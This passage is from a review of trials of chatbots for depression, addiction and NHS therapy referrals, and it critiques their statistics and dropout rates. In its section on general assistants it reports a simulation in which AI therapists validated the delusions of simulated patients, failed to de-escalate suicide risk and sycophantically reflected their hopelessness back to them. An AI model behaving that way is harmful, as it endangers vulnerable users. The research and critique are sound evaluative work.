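Even the benefit over no chatbot is uncertain. For ChatMind, the team used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. After correction for testing eight hypotheses, the p-value for depression was 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. A two-tailed test would have doubled it. For ChatGPT, the team used a two-tailed test but did not correct the p-value, because they had not planned that comparison as a hypothesis.

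Many participants also dropped out, but it is hard to tell how many. According to the paper's text, 64% of ChatMind users, 60% of ChatGPT users and 65% of the control group completed the final survey. A table in the same paper lists dropout rates of 66%, 47% and 44%, which would leave only 15 of ChatMind's 44 users. The figures may use different definitions of dropout, but either way the analysis relies heavily on statistical estimates for participants who left.

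Among ChatGPT users, 62% completed all their sessions, compared with 39% of ChatMind users, but it is unclear whether people preferred ChatGPT. The app tracked ChatMind sessions, while ChatGPT users only confirmed each week that they had done theirs. ChatMind users also had to obtain a promotional code first.

Kuta had worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped to develop the chatbot. The team recruited some participants through another app with the same parent company. Researchers without ties to the company did the analysis, and any bias would more likely have favoured ChatMind, so these ties are unlikely to explain the lack of a difference.

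An earlier trial had the opposite result. According to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, 148 Chinese students used either XiaoE, an e-book or a generic chatbot, and XiaoE did best on depression. That trial took place before ChatGPT, when generic chatbots were much worse at holding a conversation, so the gap between specialised and general products may have shrunk since. Kuta's participants mostly used GPT-4o, which is now old too.

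### Compared with other digital self-help

Many services already offer online courses and workbooks, which cost little to provide, so a chatbot that delivers the same material needs to have some advantage over them. The clearest advantage so far is that people use the chatbot more than they use the courses and workbooks.

*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa and colleagues) randomly assigned 1,187 Japanese adults to an online CBT course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. In the AI version, software compared what users wrote with 28,718 records from earlier users. An animated character then offered sympathy, or the program suggested how to improve an answer, for example when someone had entered a feeling where the exercise asked for a thought. In the version without AI, the character kept a neutral face and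 replied with phrases like "Uh-huh". Both course groups were told only that they would get "the latest technology", so they did not know which version they had. This blinding, which few chatbot trials achieve, removes much of the effect of expectation from the comparison.

About half of the participants in each group did the exercise in the first week. By week six, participation had fallen to around 30% without AI feedback but only to the low 40s with it. Average depression scores on the PHQ-9 were no lower with AI feedback. They were 7.90 with it and 7.75 without it at seven weeks, and 7.37 and 7.17 three months later. Neither version did significantly better than the waiting list.

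So and colleagues also looked at people who had at least mild symptoms and completed three or more of the six sessions. Fewer users of the AI version than people on the waiting list scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 at the three-month follow-up. But the waiting list had no sessions to complete, so the filter kept about 80% of that group and 38% of the AI group. The analysis therefore compares AI users who persisted with people on the waiting list who might not have. The trial was published in 2026, but its ethics approval number, 20150807, suggests it was planned around 2015, and the software was not a generative chatbot. The trial is a good test of whether sympathetic, tailored feedback helps, but it provides little evidence about what current language models can do.

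McFadyen and colleagues tested a generative product, Limbic Care, on 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores. The app taught CBT through conversation, while the control group got the same lessons and exercises in a digital workbook. Over six weeks, the app group opened the app 9.6 times on average, and the control group opened the workbook 3.9 times. The app group spent 61 minutes on the app and the control group spent 16 on the workbook, not counting time spent on printed copies, which one in ten workbook users had made and the researchers could not track.

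Depression scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.46 points with the app and 3.13 with the workbook, though the workbook group had started about a point higher. Unlike Kuta's trial, this one was large enough to make the lack of a difference informative. Multiplying the estimated weekly differences by six gives intervals that exclude a gap of one point or more in either direction on both questionnaires. A separate analysis found the results about six times as likely if the two tools work equally well as if they do not.

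The trial's weaknesses mostly concern the workbook. Limbic, which makes the app and employs the researchers, also wrote the workbook, so it was not an independent standard. The researchers had planned to measure how much of the therapy people completed, but switched to time spent because they could not track individual pages of the workbook. They had also planned a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is worse than another by more than a margin chosen in advance. They tested for superiority instead, which cannot show that two treatments are equal. These weaknesses would not hide a large advantage for the app.

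The trial had no waiting-list group, so it cannot show whether either tool worked. An improvement of about three points after 16 minutes with a workbook suggests that much of the change came from natural recovery and regression to the mean. McFadyen and colleagues disagree, noting that people who spent more time with either tool improved faster and that users who chose the app's guided sessions had larger reductions in anxiety. But users decided how much to do. Someone who is starting to feel better may have more energy for exercises, and someone who gets nothing out of an app will usually stop using it.

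Shoshani and colleagues, who tested Kai, relied on the same kind of evidence. Lonelier students wrote about twice as much to Kai and their anxiety improved more, and in a statistical model the extra messages accounted for the extra improvement. The researchers warn that they had not planned this analysis in advance. The Japanese and Limbic Care trials are a better test of whether more use brings more relief, because random assignment produced the difference in use. In both trials, the group that did more felt no better than the other group. They may still have done too little. Limbic Care's users averaged an hour over six weeks without reminders from the researchers, while Kai's users averaged 83 minutes a week with daily prompts.

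### How good a single session looks

Limbic has also published a much more favorable result. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), 227 people each took part in one live session. Some talked to a standard language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), some to one of the same models with Limbic's "cognitive layer" software added, and some to a licensed CBT therapist. The software checks each message for things such as signs of a crisis, adjusts the model's instructions accordingly, and checks the reply before the user receives it.

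Twenty-two clinicians then scored the anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of how well a therapist practises CBT, including skills such as structuring a session and guiding clients to question their own thoughts. The models with Limbic's layer scored 43% higher on average than the models alone and also outscored the human therapists. Limbic reports that 74.3% of the AI sessions beat the top 10% of the human ones.

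Blinding the raters was important because clinicians who knew they were reading a chatbot's words might have scored it lower. But the study measured whether a conversation looked like good CBT to people trained in CBT. The raters saw only text, so therapists got no credit for tone of voice or well-judged silences. A model that follows a session plan without tiring or losing track has an advantage on such a scale, especially when its designers built it to deliver CBT.

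To get better, a patient has to come back after the session, try the exercises in daily life and find that these help with their particular problem. A rating of one transcript doesn't measure any of this. By the sixth week of McFadyen and colleagues' trial, the average participant opened Limbic Care once a week and spent five minutes on it, which gave even skilful replies little chance to work.

Limbic's study includes recovery data from nearly 9,000 users of its app. City AM's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that 51.7% of those with the most exposure to the cognitive layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less. But the layer is active mostly in structured therapy sessions and little in casual chat, so exposure depends largely on how people choose to use the app. Some users were also seeing human therapists in England's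 public health service. The higher recovery rate could therefore reflect the layer, the users' motivation or the care they were getting elsewhere. When researchers at the same company randomly assigned people to the app or a workbook, the app's users did not recover any better.

### What specialised design adds

"Specialised" can refer to at least three things: therapeutic content, a model that can discuss it, and added instructions and checks that keep the model to a clinical method. The trials isolate some of these better than others. McFadyen and colleagues tested different ways of delivering the same content, and found that conversation increased use but did not reduce symptoms further. When Rollwage and colleagues added clinical instructions and checks to existing models, clinicians judged the sessions to be much better. Only Kuta compared the effects of a specialised generative chatbot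 and a modern general assistant on patients' symptoms, and that trial was too small to establish which works better.

Therabot and Kai, both specialised chatbots, had the best results against waiting lists. But both teams also prompted users daily and had people ready to step in, and neither trial included a general assistant with the same support. The benefit could therefore come from the specialisation, the prompts or the human backup. Comparing results across trials will not separate these explanations either. The October 2026 review *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found that student trials lasted from one to 16 weeks and used controls ranging from waiting lists to other chatbots, and concluded that this variety limits direct comparison.

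The case for specialised design therefore rests, for now, more on conversation quality and safety than on greater symptom relief. Limbic has already run the same language models with and without its clinical layer, but for only one session per person. A direct test of symptom relief would run both versions for two or three months and measure symptoms at the end. It would need about 800 people with complete data to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. This is feasible, since Shoshani's team recruited more people than that from Israeli universities alone.

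## Do chatbots help people with addiction?

Chatbots probably help some smokers quit. For alcohol and other drugs, the trials are small, their results are mixed, and almost all of them tested programs that predate today's language models. Unlike depression researchers, addiction researchers can check some of what participants tell them with a breath or urine test.

### Smoking

The largest body of evidence concerns tobacco. Liu, Calle and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot*, cite a meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 58,796 participants. It found that chatbot users were 1.29 times as likely as controls to be abstinent at six months (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.46). If 10% of the controls quit, about 12.9% of the chatbot users would, which is one extra quitter for every 35 or so chatbot users. The controls also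 received support: usual care with counselling and medication, a quitting app without a chatbot, or written tips.

The total of 58,796 makes the evidence look broader than it is. *A systematic review of chatbot-assisted interventions for substance use* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of a quitting app with 57,214 participants. If that study is one of the five, as the total suggests, the other four had fewer than 1,600 people between them. In the large study, 79.6% of people with the chatbot quit, compared with 73.4% of people without it. Quit rates that high are hard to believe for everyone who downloads an app, so they probably describe only the people who answered a follow-up survey. The adjusted odds ratio of 1.36 also makes the difference look larger than it was. The share who quit was only about 8% higher with the chatbot, and odds ratios exaggerate differences when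 most people in both groups succeed.

A smaller primary care trial of a chatbot called Dejal@Bot is more convincing. The researchers confirmed abstinence with a biochemical test, and 26% of chatbot users had stopped smoking, compared with 18.8% of controls. That is one extra quitter for every 14 people who used the chatbot, although the interval around the odds ratio (1.00 to 2.31) only just excludes a harmful effect.

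The share of smokers who drop out of these trials ranges from 14% to 80%. Programs that help people quit generally have this problem. Liu and colleagues cite a large American telephone quitline that could not reach 61% of its callers seven months later.

Developers of stop-smoking programs have started to add generative AI. The QuitBot team developed its chatbot over four years in eleven design steps, including diary studies and a pilot trial, and eventually added a fine-tuned language model to answer open-ended questions. Liu and colleagues built Aipaca on GPT-4 and instructed it to follow the standard steps of a counselling session, from asking about past attempts to setting a quit date. It scored 81% on a certification exam for tobacco counsellors (the pass mark is 70%). After one session, 29 smokers knew more about the risks and felt readier to quit. The study had no control group and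 ended too soon to show whether anybody stopped smoking.

Older results may also not hold today. Users of MIBot, a chatbot that combined scripts with an earlier kind of language model, became less satisfied with it after ChatGPT came out, which Liu and colleagues attribute to rising expectations. A program that kept smokers interested in 2019 might lose their interest much faster now.

### Alcohol

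The most detailed recent trial for alcohol tested Echo, a scripted chatbot that appears on a tablet as a three-dimensional animated therapist with a synthetic voice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)*, randomly assigned 93 inpatients at a hospital in Fuyang, China, to usual treatment with or without Echo. Usual treatment was a four-week stay with medication for withdrawal, daily exercise and education about alcohol. Echo led patients through ten sessions that combined CBT, mindfulness and motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Of the 47 patients who got Echo, 39 completed all ten sessions.

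Craving was low in hospital and rose in both groups after discharge, but it rose less in the Echo group. On a 0-to-10 scale, the rise was 1.8 points smaller at one month and 2.0 points smaller at three months. Li and colleagues cite a proposal that one point is enough to be clinically meaningful.

The results for relapse are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues defined relapse as heavy drinking in the past 14 days. They counted every patient they could not reach as having relapsed, because people who start drinking again often avoid researchers out of shame. They then repeated the analysis under other assumptions.

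| How the analysis treats missing patients | Relapsed at 1 month: Echo v control | Relapsed at 3 months: Echo v control |
|---|---|---|
| All relapsed (main analysis) | 48.9% v 69.6% | 72.3% v 73.9% |
| Left out | 35.1% v 67.4% | 50.0% v 68.4% |
| Worst case for Echo | 48.9% v 63.0% | 72.3% v 56.5% |
| Best case for Echo | 27.7% v 69.6% | 27.7% v 73.9% |

At one month, the difference is statistically significant in every row except the worst case. At three months, it is significant only in the best case. Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit did not last.

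However, based on the percentages, 21 of the 47 Echo patients were missing by three months, compared with 8 of the 46 controls. Counting missing patients as relapsed therefore raises the relapse rate much more in the Echo group. Like the one-month benefit, the finding that the benefit had gone by three months depends on assumptions about missing patients, so the trial cannot show whether Echo prevented relapse for that long.

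The missing patients also cast some doubt on the craving result. In the main analysis, Li and colleagues filled each gap with the patient's last recorded score. For patients who dropped out straight after discharge, that score came from the hospital ward, where craving was low. More Echo patients dropped out, so this method could have created part of the benefit. A second method gave similar results, but it assumed that missing patients resembled remaining patients with similar records. Li and colleagues calculated that the one-month result would no longer be statistically significant if the missing Echo patients' craving was about 2.5 points higher than assumed. They consider this unlikely, but they also suspect that these patients were drinking again, so a gap of that size seems plausible.

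An earlier trial found no significant benefit for drinking. In *Contrasting a Mobile App With a Conversational Chatbot for Reducing Alcohol Consumption*, Dulin, Mertz and colleagues (2022) built a chatbot with the same content as an existing app, Step Away. They recruited hazardous drinkers through Facebook and randomly assigned them to the app, the chatbot or a waiting list. Among the 150 people in the final analysis, all three groups cut down considerably over 12 weeks, with no significant difference between them. The improvement on the waiting list is not surprising, because everyone had said they wanted to drink less, and answering detailed questions about their drinking may itself have encouraged them to cut down.

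People used the app for an average of 51 days and the chatbot for 27. Dulin and colleagues had expected the chatbot to hold people's attention better because it started conversations, while the app waited for users to open a feature. The chatbot group did become readier to change than the others. In the Limbic Care trial, conversation increased use compared with a workbook, but the Step Away result suggests that this advantage depends on the quality of the conversation and on the alternative.

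### Methamphetamine and other drugs

No medication works well for methamphetamine addiction, so patients depend on psychological treatment, which many abandon. In *Chatbot-assisted therapy for patients with methamphetamine use disorder*, Lee, Liaw and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chatbot could help 99 outpatients at a psychiatric centre in Taiwan. The chatbot, which ran on the messaging app Line, sent reminders, asked about mood every day and gave access to an eight-session video course in mindfulness and relapse prevention. The control group took a course on the same themes in person.

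Over six months, 19.5% of urine samples from the chatbot group tested positive for methamphetamine, compared with 29.6% from the control group. Urine tests don't depend on what patients choose to report, which matters because everyone in the trial knew who had the chatbot. But the tests usually detect only use in the past three to five days, and the visits were a month apart, so both groups could have used the drug more often than the results suggest.

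Many samples were also missing. Six monthly visits would have produced about 300 samples from each group, but the chatbot group gave 209 and the control group 169. The share of positive samples would have been about 44% in the chatbot group and 60% in the control group if every missing sample had been positive, and about 14% and 17% if every one had been negative. The chatbot group would have done better in both cases, so its advantage is plausible, but the size is uncertain. The advantage may also come more from the reminders and round-the-clock access than from conversation, since the control group had much less contact.

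The main aim of the Taiwanese trial was to keep patients in treatment. In the chatbot group, 66% stayed for the full six months, compared with 51% of controls, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across both groups, 41 people dropped out, 17 of them because they went to prison. The review *Digital health interventions for people who use methamphetamine* found only three studies of chatbots or virtual agents for methamphetamine use, so there is little other evidence to compare with this result.

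Woebot's programme for substance use covered both alcohol and other drugs. The first study, *A Therapeutic Relational Agent for Reducing Problematic Substance Use (Woebot)* (Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues, 2021), tested it on 101 American adults for eight weeks, without a control group. The 51 who completed the final survey reported 9.3 fewer occasions of substance use per month than at the start.

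A later trial compared Woebot with a waiting list in 180 adults. Woebot users reported 9.1 fewer occasions of substance use and people on the waiting list 3.3 fewer, according to *Study*, Lovett's news report on the trial. The fall on the waiting list was more than a third as large as the fall with Woebot, so part of such an improvement can happen without a chatbot. The difference of 5.8 occasions was statistically significant, but by the figures in Lee and colleagues' 2024 review, whether people were given Woebot explained only about 3% of the variation in how much they changed. This is an effect size of roughly 0.35.

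There are other reasons for caution. People on the waiting list had more severe problems at the start, and the groups did not differ significantly on the secondary measures of substance use and mood. Four of the researchers worked for Woebot's maker, and all the results were self-reported. Of the participants, 77% named alcohol as a problem, 28% cannabis and 12% stimulants, so the trial provides much more evidence about drinking than about other drugs.

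Woebot's last addiction trial had a better comparison. The researchers set out to compare the programme with weekly fact sheets on alcohol and drugs in 258 people, and measured substance use for up to 12 weeks (registration copied by Syfrah, 2021). CED Clinic's *A relational agent for treating substance use in adults*, a summary of the published abstract, reports that use fell significantly more with Woebot among the 202 people analysed, but gives no effect size. A large difference would be the best evidence so far that a scripted chatbot helps more than information alone, but few patients would notice a difference of one or two occasions of use a month.

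### Why all 13 experiments counted as successes

In their 2024 review, Lee and colleagues found 13 experiments on chatbots for substance use and reported significant effects in all of them. This result is suspicious because, even if every chatbot worked and each study had the customary 80% chance of detecting the effect, the chance of all 13 succeeding would be only about 5% (0.8^13).

The main explanation is that the review counted a study as a success if almost any outcome had improved. Some of the studies had no control group, including Woebot's first study and *Virtual Digital Psychotherapist App–Based Treatment in Patients With Methamphetamine Use Disorder (Echo-APP)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which piloted an earlier version of Echo with methamphetamine users. Others measured motivation or confidence rather than drug use. The review also counted Step Away as a success, although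 its chatbot had reduced drinking no more than a waiting list. It cites a correlation between using either version of the program and drinking less, but, as with Limbic Care, heavier use may be a result of improvement rather than its cause.

Two of the smoking studies compared versions of a chatbot: one tested it with and without reflective feedback, and the other compared motivational interviewing with a confrontational style. Participants improved with both versions in each study, and neither version did better than the other. Lee and colleagues infer that chatbots work whatever theory they are based on. But the results would be the same if the chatbots had no effect and smokers who sign up for a study tend to become more motivated anyway.

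The review also seems to misreport one trial, which covered alcohol, tobacco and cannabis. For smoking, it gives an odds ratio of 0.74 "for the intervention group" and 0.62 "for the control group". An odds ratio compares two groups, so a single group cannot have one. The review labels the figures ITT and CC, which normally stand for intention-to-treat and complete-case, two ways to analyse the same comparison. If that is what the labels mean here, the result was significant among people with complete data but not when the analysis included everyone, because the confidence interval then reached 1.01.

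Participants' ratings don't clearly show whether chatbots help, either. The share who found a chatbot useful ranged from 8.3% to 100% across studies, and the 100% figure came from a study of six people.

### Whom the trials left out

The trials mostly excluded people at the greatest risk. Woebot's waiting-list trial excluded people with a history of severe drug or alcohol use, opioid misuse without medication treatment, or an opioid overdose or suicide attempt within the past year, according to *W-SUDs for COVID-19*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial registration. Dulin and colleagues excluded the heaviest drinkers for safety reasons and sent them a list of treatment services. Li and colleagues treated hospital patients, but excluded anyone with another psychiatric or neurological illness or a family history of mental illness. Prochaska and colleagues cite a national survey in which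 47% of Americans with a substance use disorder also had a mental illness, so excluding people with other psychiatric illnesses removes a large share of ordinary patients.

Early trials reasonably excluded people in danger, so the lack of reported adverse events in a trial like Echo's is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for someone who uses opioids alone at home.

The evidence that chatbots better suit people with milder problems is less clear than reviews suggest. In the Taiwanese trial, patients with more severe addiction left treatment sooner. But in Woebot's first study, only 27% of people with the lowest eligible screening score completed the final survey, compared with nearly 60% of those with higher scores. People with mild problems may have lost interest or felt they no longer needed help.

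### Why addiction needs its own safety rules

A chatbot for addiction, like one for depression, needs to recognise when someone is thinking of suicide, but its users will also have emergencies in which they don't want to die. Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, name withdrawal, overdose and decisions about medication as hazards that call for more cautious rules.

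A heavy drinker who stops abruptly can have seizures or delirium from withdrawal, which is why the patients in Fuyang got medication for their first days in hospital. If such a person tells a chatbot that they have thrown away every bottle in the house, congratulating them could be the wrong reply. Relapse can also be dangerous for people who use opioids, because tolerance falls during abstinence and they may overdose on an amount they used to survive.

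Software that looks for suicidal language can miss signs of overdose or withdrawal. Woebot's detection system searched for several hundred phrases about self-harm, and Prochaska and colleagues told participants that the program was not designed to deal with overdose. Someone who writes that they are shaking and have not slept since they quit may be in withdrawal, but they have not mentioned self-harm. Lee and colleagues found helpline numbers in the studies they reviewed in 2024, but no clear procedure for detecting a crisis or responding to one.

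Medication questions are difficult for chatbots because they sound routine. A patient on buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, may ask what to do about a missed dose or lingering withdrawal symptoms. The right answer depends on what else the patient has taken and when, which a chatbot cannot check. Comulada and colleagues propose that the chatbot refer such patients to a clinician.

Drug use can also get people into trouble with the law, which rarely happens with depression. A chatbot needs a policy for users who ask how to obtain drugs or hide their use, and its records could harm users if they leaked. A language model can also pick up stigmatising words from its training text, and a person who feels judged after a relapse may stop talking when they most need help. One patient who tested Suzy initially felt that they had let the chatbot down by missing a goal, but its reply put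 them at ease.

### Suzy: from a script to a language model

Comulada and colleagues designed the chatbot Suzy to help people in addiction treatment between appointments and between contacts with a recovery coach, someone who has been through addiction and now supports others. The first version was scripted. After interviewing 12 health professionals and 8 patients, the team gave it menus for tasks such as handling a craving, finding a support group or calling a helpline. Eight people with experience of drug use tried it in 2022 and found it very easy to use, with an average usability score of 93 out of 100, where 68 is typical. They liked having it late at night, when case managers don't answer. They did not want it to replace people, and one wanted to talk to "somebody that has been in my shoes".

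ChatGPT came out as the team was finishing these tests, and they decided to rebuild Suzy around a language model. A person in the middle of a craving may not be able to work out which menu button describes what they need. With a language model, they could just type it. But the team could no longer read every reply in advance, so they had to find other ways to control the risky ones.

At first, a single component sorted incoming messages and sent each to the right part of the program. When seven experts tested it, its decisions about which messages were dangerous did not match theirs closely enough, even after the developers rewrote the instructions and tried different models. Four of the experts then each judged 50 messages that a language model had written, based on real questions from people struggling with drug use. For each message, they answered yes, no or maybe to whether Suzy should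 respond with a safety message. The developers used the answers to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that is used only to check each message before the program does anything else.

The new Suzy handles messages in three ways. If a message suggests urgent danger, the user gets a safety message with scripted information on how to reach human help, since a wrong word could do the most harm at that point. If the danger is unclear, Suzy asks a follow-up question. All other messages go to a language model, which can help with cravings, local services or preparing for an appointment.

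This is a sensible design, but the safety check relies on only two hundred messages, which is not many for the range of things people say about drugs. The experts also differed in how much risk they would tolerate, and because each judged a different set of messages, the developers could not tell how often two experts would disagree about the same one. The developers therefore erred on the side of caution, but people may stop confiding in a program that keeps giving them a hotline number.

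The team also moved Suzy from Telegram to a messaging service that meets American health privacy standards, and OpenAI has agreed not to keep users' data. The prototype's platform still lacked full end-to-end encryption.

Patients tested only the scripted version of Suzy, so the score of 93 does not apply to the new version. Experts have reviewed the new version, and patients on medication for opioid addiction are trying it in a pilot. Comulada and colleagues did not measure whether either version reduces drug use, but a study of this is under way.

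### How general assistants respond

Suzy's users have support from a clinic and agreed to its limits before they started. Someone who opens ChatGPT after a bad night of drinking may have no such support and may not have agreed to any limits. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated courses of counselling for alcohol use disorder to find out how widely used chatbots handle such conversations.

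The study used 15 invented patients, based on five types of problem drinker from a national American survey. Each type came in three versions: one who saw no need to change, one who was considering it and one who had already begun. A language model played the patient and updated its scores for ten psychological states, such as hopelessness and craving, after every exchange. Between sessions, the program made up a week in the patient's life, which could include a relapse or a decision to quit counselling.

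The patients met six kinds of "therapist". The first was ChatGPT with almost no instructions, as an ordinary user would find it. The second and third were ChatGPT and Gemini with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing and for crises. The fourth was Character.AI's "Psychologist", a character with more than 91 million conversations. For comparison, the researchers added a booklet on drinking from a US government institute and an AI instructed to shame patients and show no empathy. Comparing ChatGPT with and without the detailed instructions shows the effect of the instructions, while comparing ChatGPT and Gemini with the same instructions shows the effect of the model.

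Across 369 sessions with simulated patients, Steenstra and colleagues found serious failures, including AI therapists that validated patients' delusions and failed to de-escalate suicide risk. Many of the simulated patients also quit early. All 30 assigned to a deliberately harmful AI left after the first session, and patients in the other five conditions, one of which was a booklet, had 339 of a possible 600 sessions. These dropout figures are at best a rough signal, because real patients often abandon alcohol treatment too, and a language model decided when the simulated patients quit.

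Clinicians who read some of the transcripts also noticed a subtler failure that may be more relevant to everyday use. Some conversations went in circles, with the AI reflecting the patient's despair back instead of changing direction. In one, the patient's simulated thoughts were that the reply felt validating but "confirms my hopelessness". Motivational interviewing relies on reflecting what people say, but a good counsellor picks out the parts that point towards change. Training on user approval can make a model more likely to agree, and such a model may reflect a person's reasons for drinking as warmly as their reasons to stop.

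How well these results apply to real drinkers depends on how realistic the simulated patients were. Nine clinicians and students rated their realism 3.8 out of 5 on average, and one complained that the dialogue was "like a dramatic Disney movie". Language models also did most of the grading. In a test on 40 sample statements, the crisis detector classified 93% correctly.

The study tested models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. It tested them on counselling, but people who use drugs also want other kinds of help from a general assistant. The study was not designed to measure how a model responds when someone asks whether two drugs are safe together, or whether a friend who will not wake up needs an ambulance. Steenstra and colleagues have published their code, so a developer could test a current model with the same simulated patients and add questions like these.

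## What happens when chatbots enter health services and peer support?

Chatbots have entered everyday use faster than researchers have tested them on patients. The review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found only ten studies of generative models that supported treatment, and five of those used written case descriptions. In the deployments with published results, chatbots had three main jobs: taking patients' details before they see a clinician, helping people support others, and supporting people with no human involved. The jobs differ most in who checks the chatbot's output before it can affect someone in distress.

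### The front door to NHS therapy

NHS Talking Therapies provides free treatment for anxiety and depression in England, and people can refer themselves without seeing a doctor. Limbic Access, a chatbot from the company behind Limbic Care, takes these referrals on local services' websites. It checks the person's age and area and collects their contact details, which is enough to complete a referral. It then offers questions about symptoms, including the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. About 97% of people answer them, and a clinician can read the answers before the assessment. By July 2025, about 40% of Talking Therapies services used Limbic Access, according to *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) by NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

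The main evidence on access comes from a 2024 study by Johanna Habicht and colleagues, most of them from Limbic. According to The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, they compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that did not, in the three months before the launch and the three months after. They matched the services on referral numbers, recovery rates and waiting times. All the comparison services had an online referral form, so online self-referral alone would not explain a difference between the groups.

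Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 in the chatbot services, an increase of 17.5%, and from 30,425 to 32,240 in the comparison services, an increase of 6%. The published figure for the first increase is 15%, the figure you get by dividing by the final number instead of the starting number. If referrals to the chatbot services had grown by 6% too, those services would have received about 3,550 fewer referrals, or roughly 85 fewer per service each month.

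| Change in referrals | Chatbot services | Comparison services |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +17.5% | +6% |
| Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary people | +179% | −5% |

The increases among minority groups are the most encouraging result, although the 179% increase probably reflects a small number of people. Because services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, those that did might also have been advertising more or working harder to reach minority communities, and matching on past figures cannot rule this out.

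It is not clear why the chatbot attracted more people. Many patients who left comments liked the absence of a human, and people from gender minorities mentioned this more often than others. But an ordinary web form has no human in it either, as Sin (2024) points out in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*. Sin suggests that encouraging messages may have kept people going through a long list of difficult questions. The comments are not enough to settle this, because they averaged only 51 characters and came only from people who finished the referral, not from anyone who found the chatbot irritating and closed the page.

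Waiting times did not change significantly despite the additional referrals, but three months is a short time to detect longer waits. At one large provider, patients waited about 11 weeks between referral and their first treatment session, so many of the additional patients would still have been waiting when the study ended. Sin warns that more referrals may only move the bottleneck to a later stage, and asks what happened to these patients afterwards.

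### Whether those patients did better

Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, followed 64,862 patients at nine services run by that provider, Everyturn Mental Health. A third had used Limbic Access, and the rest had come through other routes, such as a phone call, a web form or a family doctor.

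| | Limbic Access | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58.0% | 27.4% |

The first two differences arose because Everyturn used the chatbot's information to book shorter assessments for milder cases, and because patients who answered the symptom questions could book their own appointment on the spot.

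The difference in recovery is much too large to attribute to the chatbot alone. That would mean that filling in a better form weeks before treatment began more than doubled a patient's chance of recovery. The chatbot's users had milder problems on average. The researchers adjusted for this using only the level of treatment each patient received, and they had no information on the age, sex or background of patients who came by other routes.

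Most of the 31-point gap in recovery rates seems to come from something other than the better information the chatbot gave clinicians, although Rollwage and colleagues believe that was the main way it helped. Among chatbot users who skipped the symptom questions, 46.9% recovered, though only 153 of them finished treatment. Their clinicians had no additional information, yet these patients' recovery rate was almost 20 percentage points higher than that of patients from other routes. The most likely explanation is the kind of person who refers themselves through a chatbot. The researchers reply that providers with the chatbot also had better overall recovery rates than matched providers without it, which would be evidence of some benefit, but not of one this large.

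NICE reviewed the evidence in 2025 and was much more cautious. It allowed services to use Limbic Access and a similar chatbot from Wysa for three years, provided the companies collect better data. NICE's committee noted in *Committee discussion* that most of the evidence came from the companies or from papers whose authors mostly had ties to them. The committee was unsure how much time the tools would save overall, and NICE does not expect them to affect patients' outcomes directly. Clinicians would use any time saved to have better conversations with patients rather than to offer more appointments.

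Limbic Access costs £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, so even a small benefit would make it good value for money. NICE calculated that a gain of 0.0003 quality-adjusted life years per referral would justify the licence fee even if the chatbot saved no time. One quality-adjusted life year equals a year in full health, so this gain is less than three hours. The calculation leaves out training and safety checks, and safety checks can be expensive.

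### Between therapy sessions

Everyturn also offered Limbic Care, the generative app, to patients in group CBT. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) compared the 150 patients who chose to use it for exercises between sessions with the 94 who used ordinary worksheets. The app's users attended about two more sessions, and their dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower and their recovery rate 25 points higher.

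These patients chose their own group, so the app's users may simply have been more committed to therapy. The groups had similar symptoms at the start, but the PHQ-9 does not measure motivation.

A randomised trial of the same app shows how misleading such a comparison can be. When McFadyen and colleagues planned the trial, they used data from 240 Talking Therapies patients to predict the app's effect. Patients who had chosen the app improved by 0.8 points more on the GAD-7 than those who had not. That advantage disappeared in the trial, which assigned participants at random. The trial's participants had no therapist, so the app may still help as an addition to group therapy, but the NHS figures cannot show that it does.

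### Helping volunteers find the words

On TalkLife, a large online peer support platform, people post about their troubles and other users, most of them untrained, reply. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) built HAILEY, a program that suggests improvements to a reply while the user is writing it (*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*). If someone posts that their job is getting more stressful every day and another user starts a reply with "Don't worry!", HAILEY might suggest replacing this with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding a question about whether the person has talked to their boss. The user writing the reply can accept, rewrite or ignore each suggestion.

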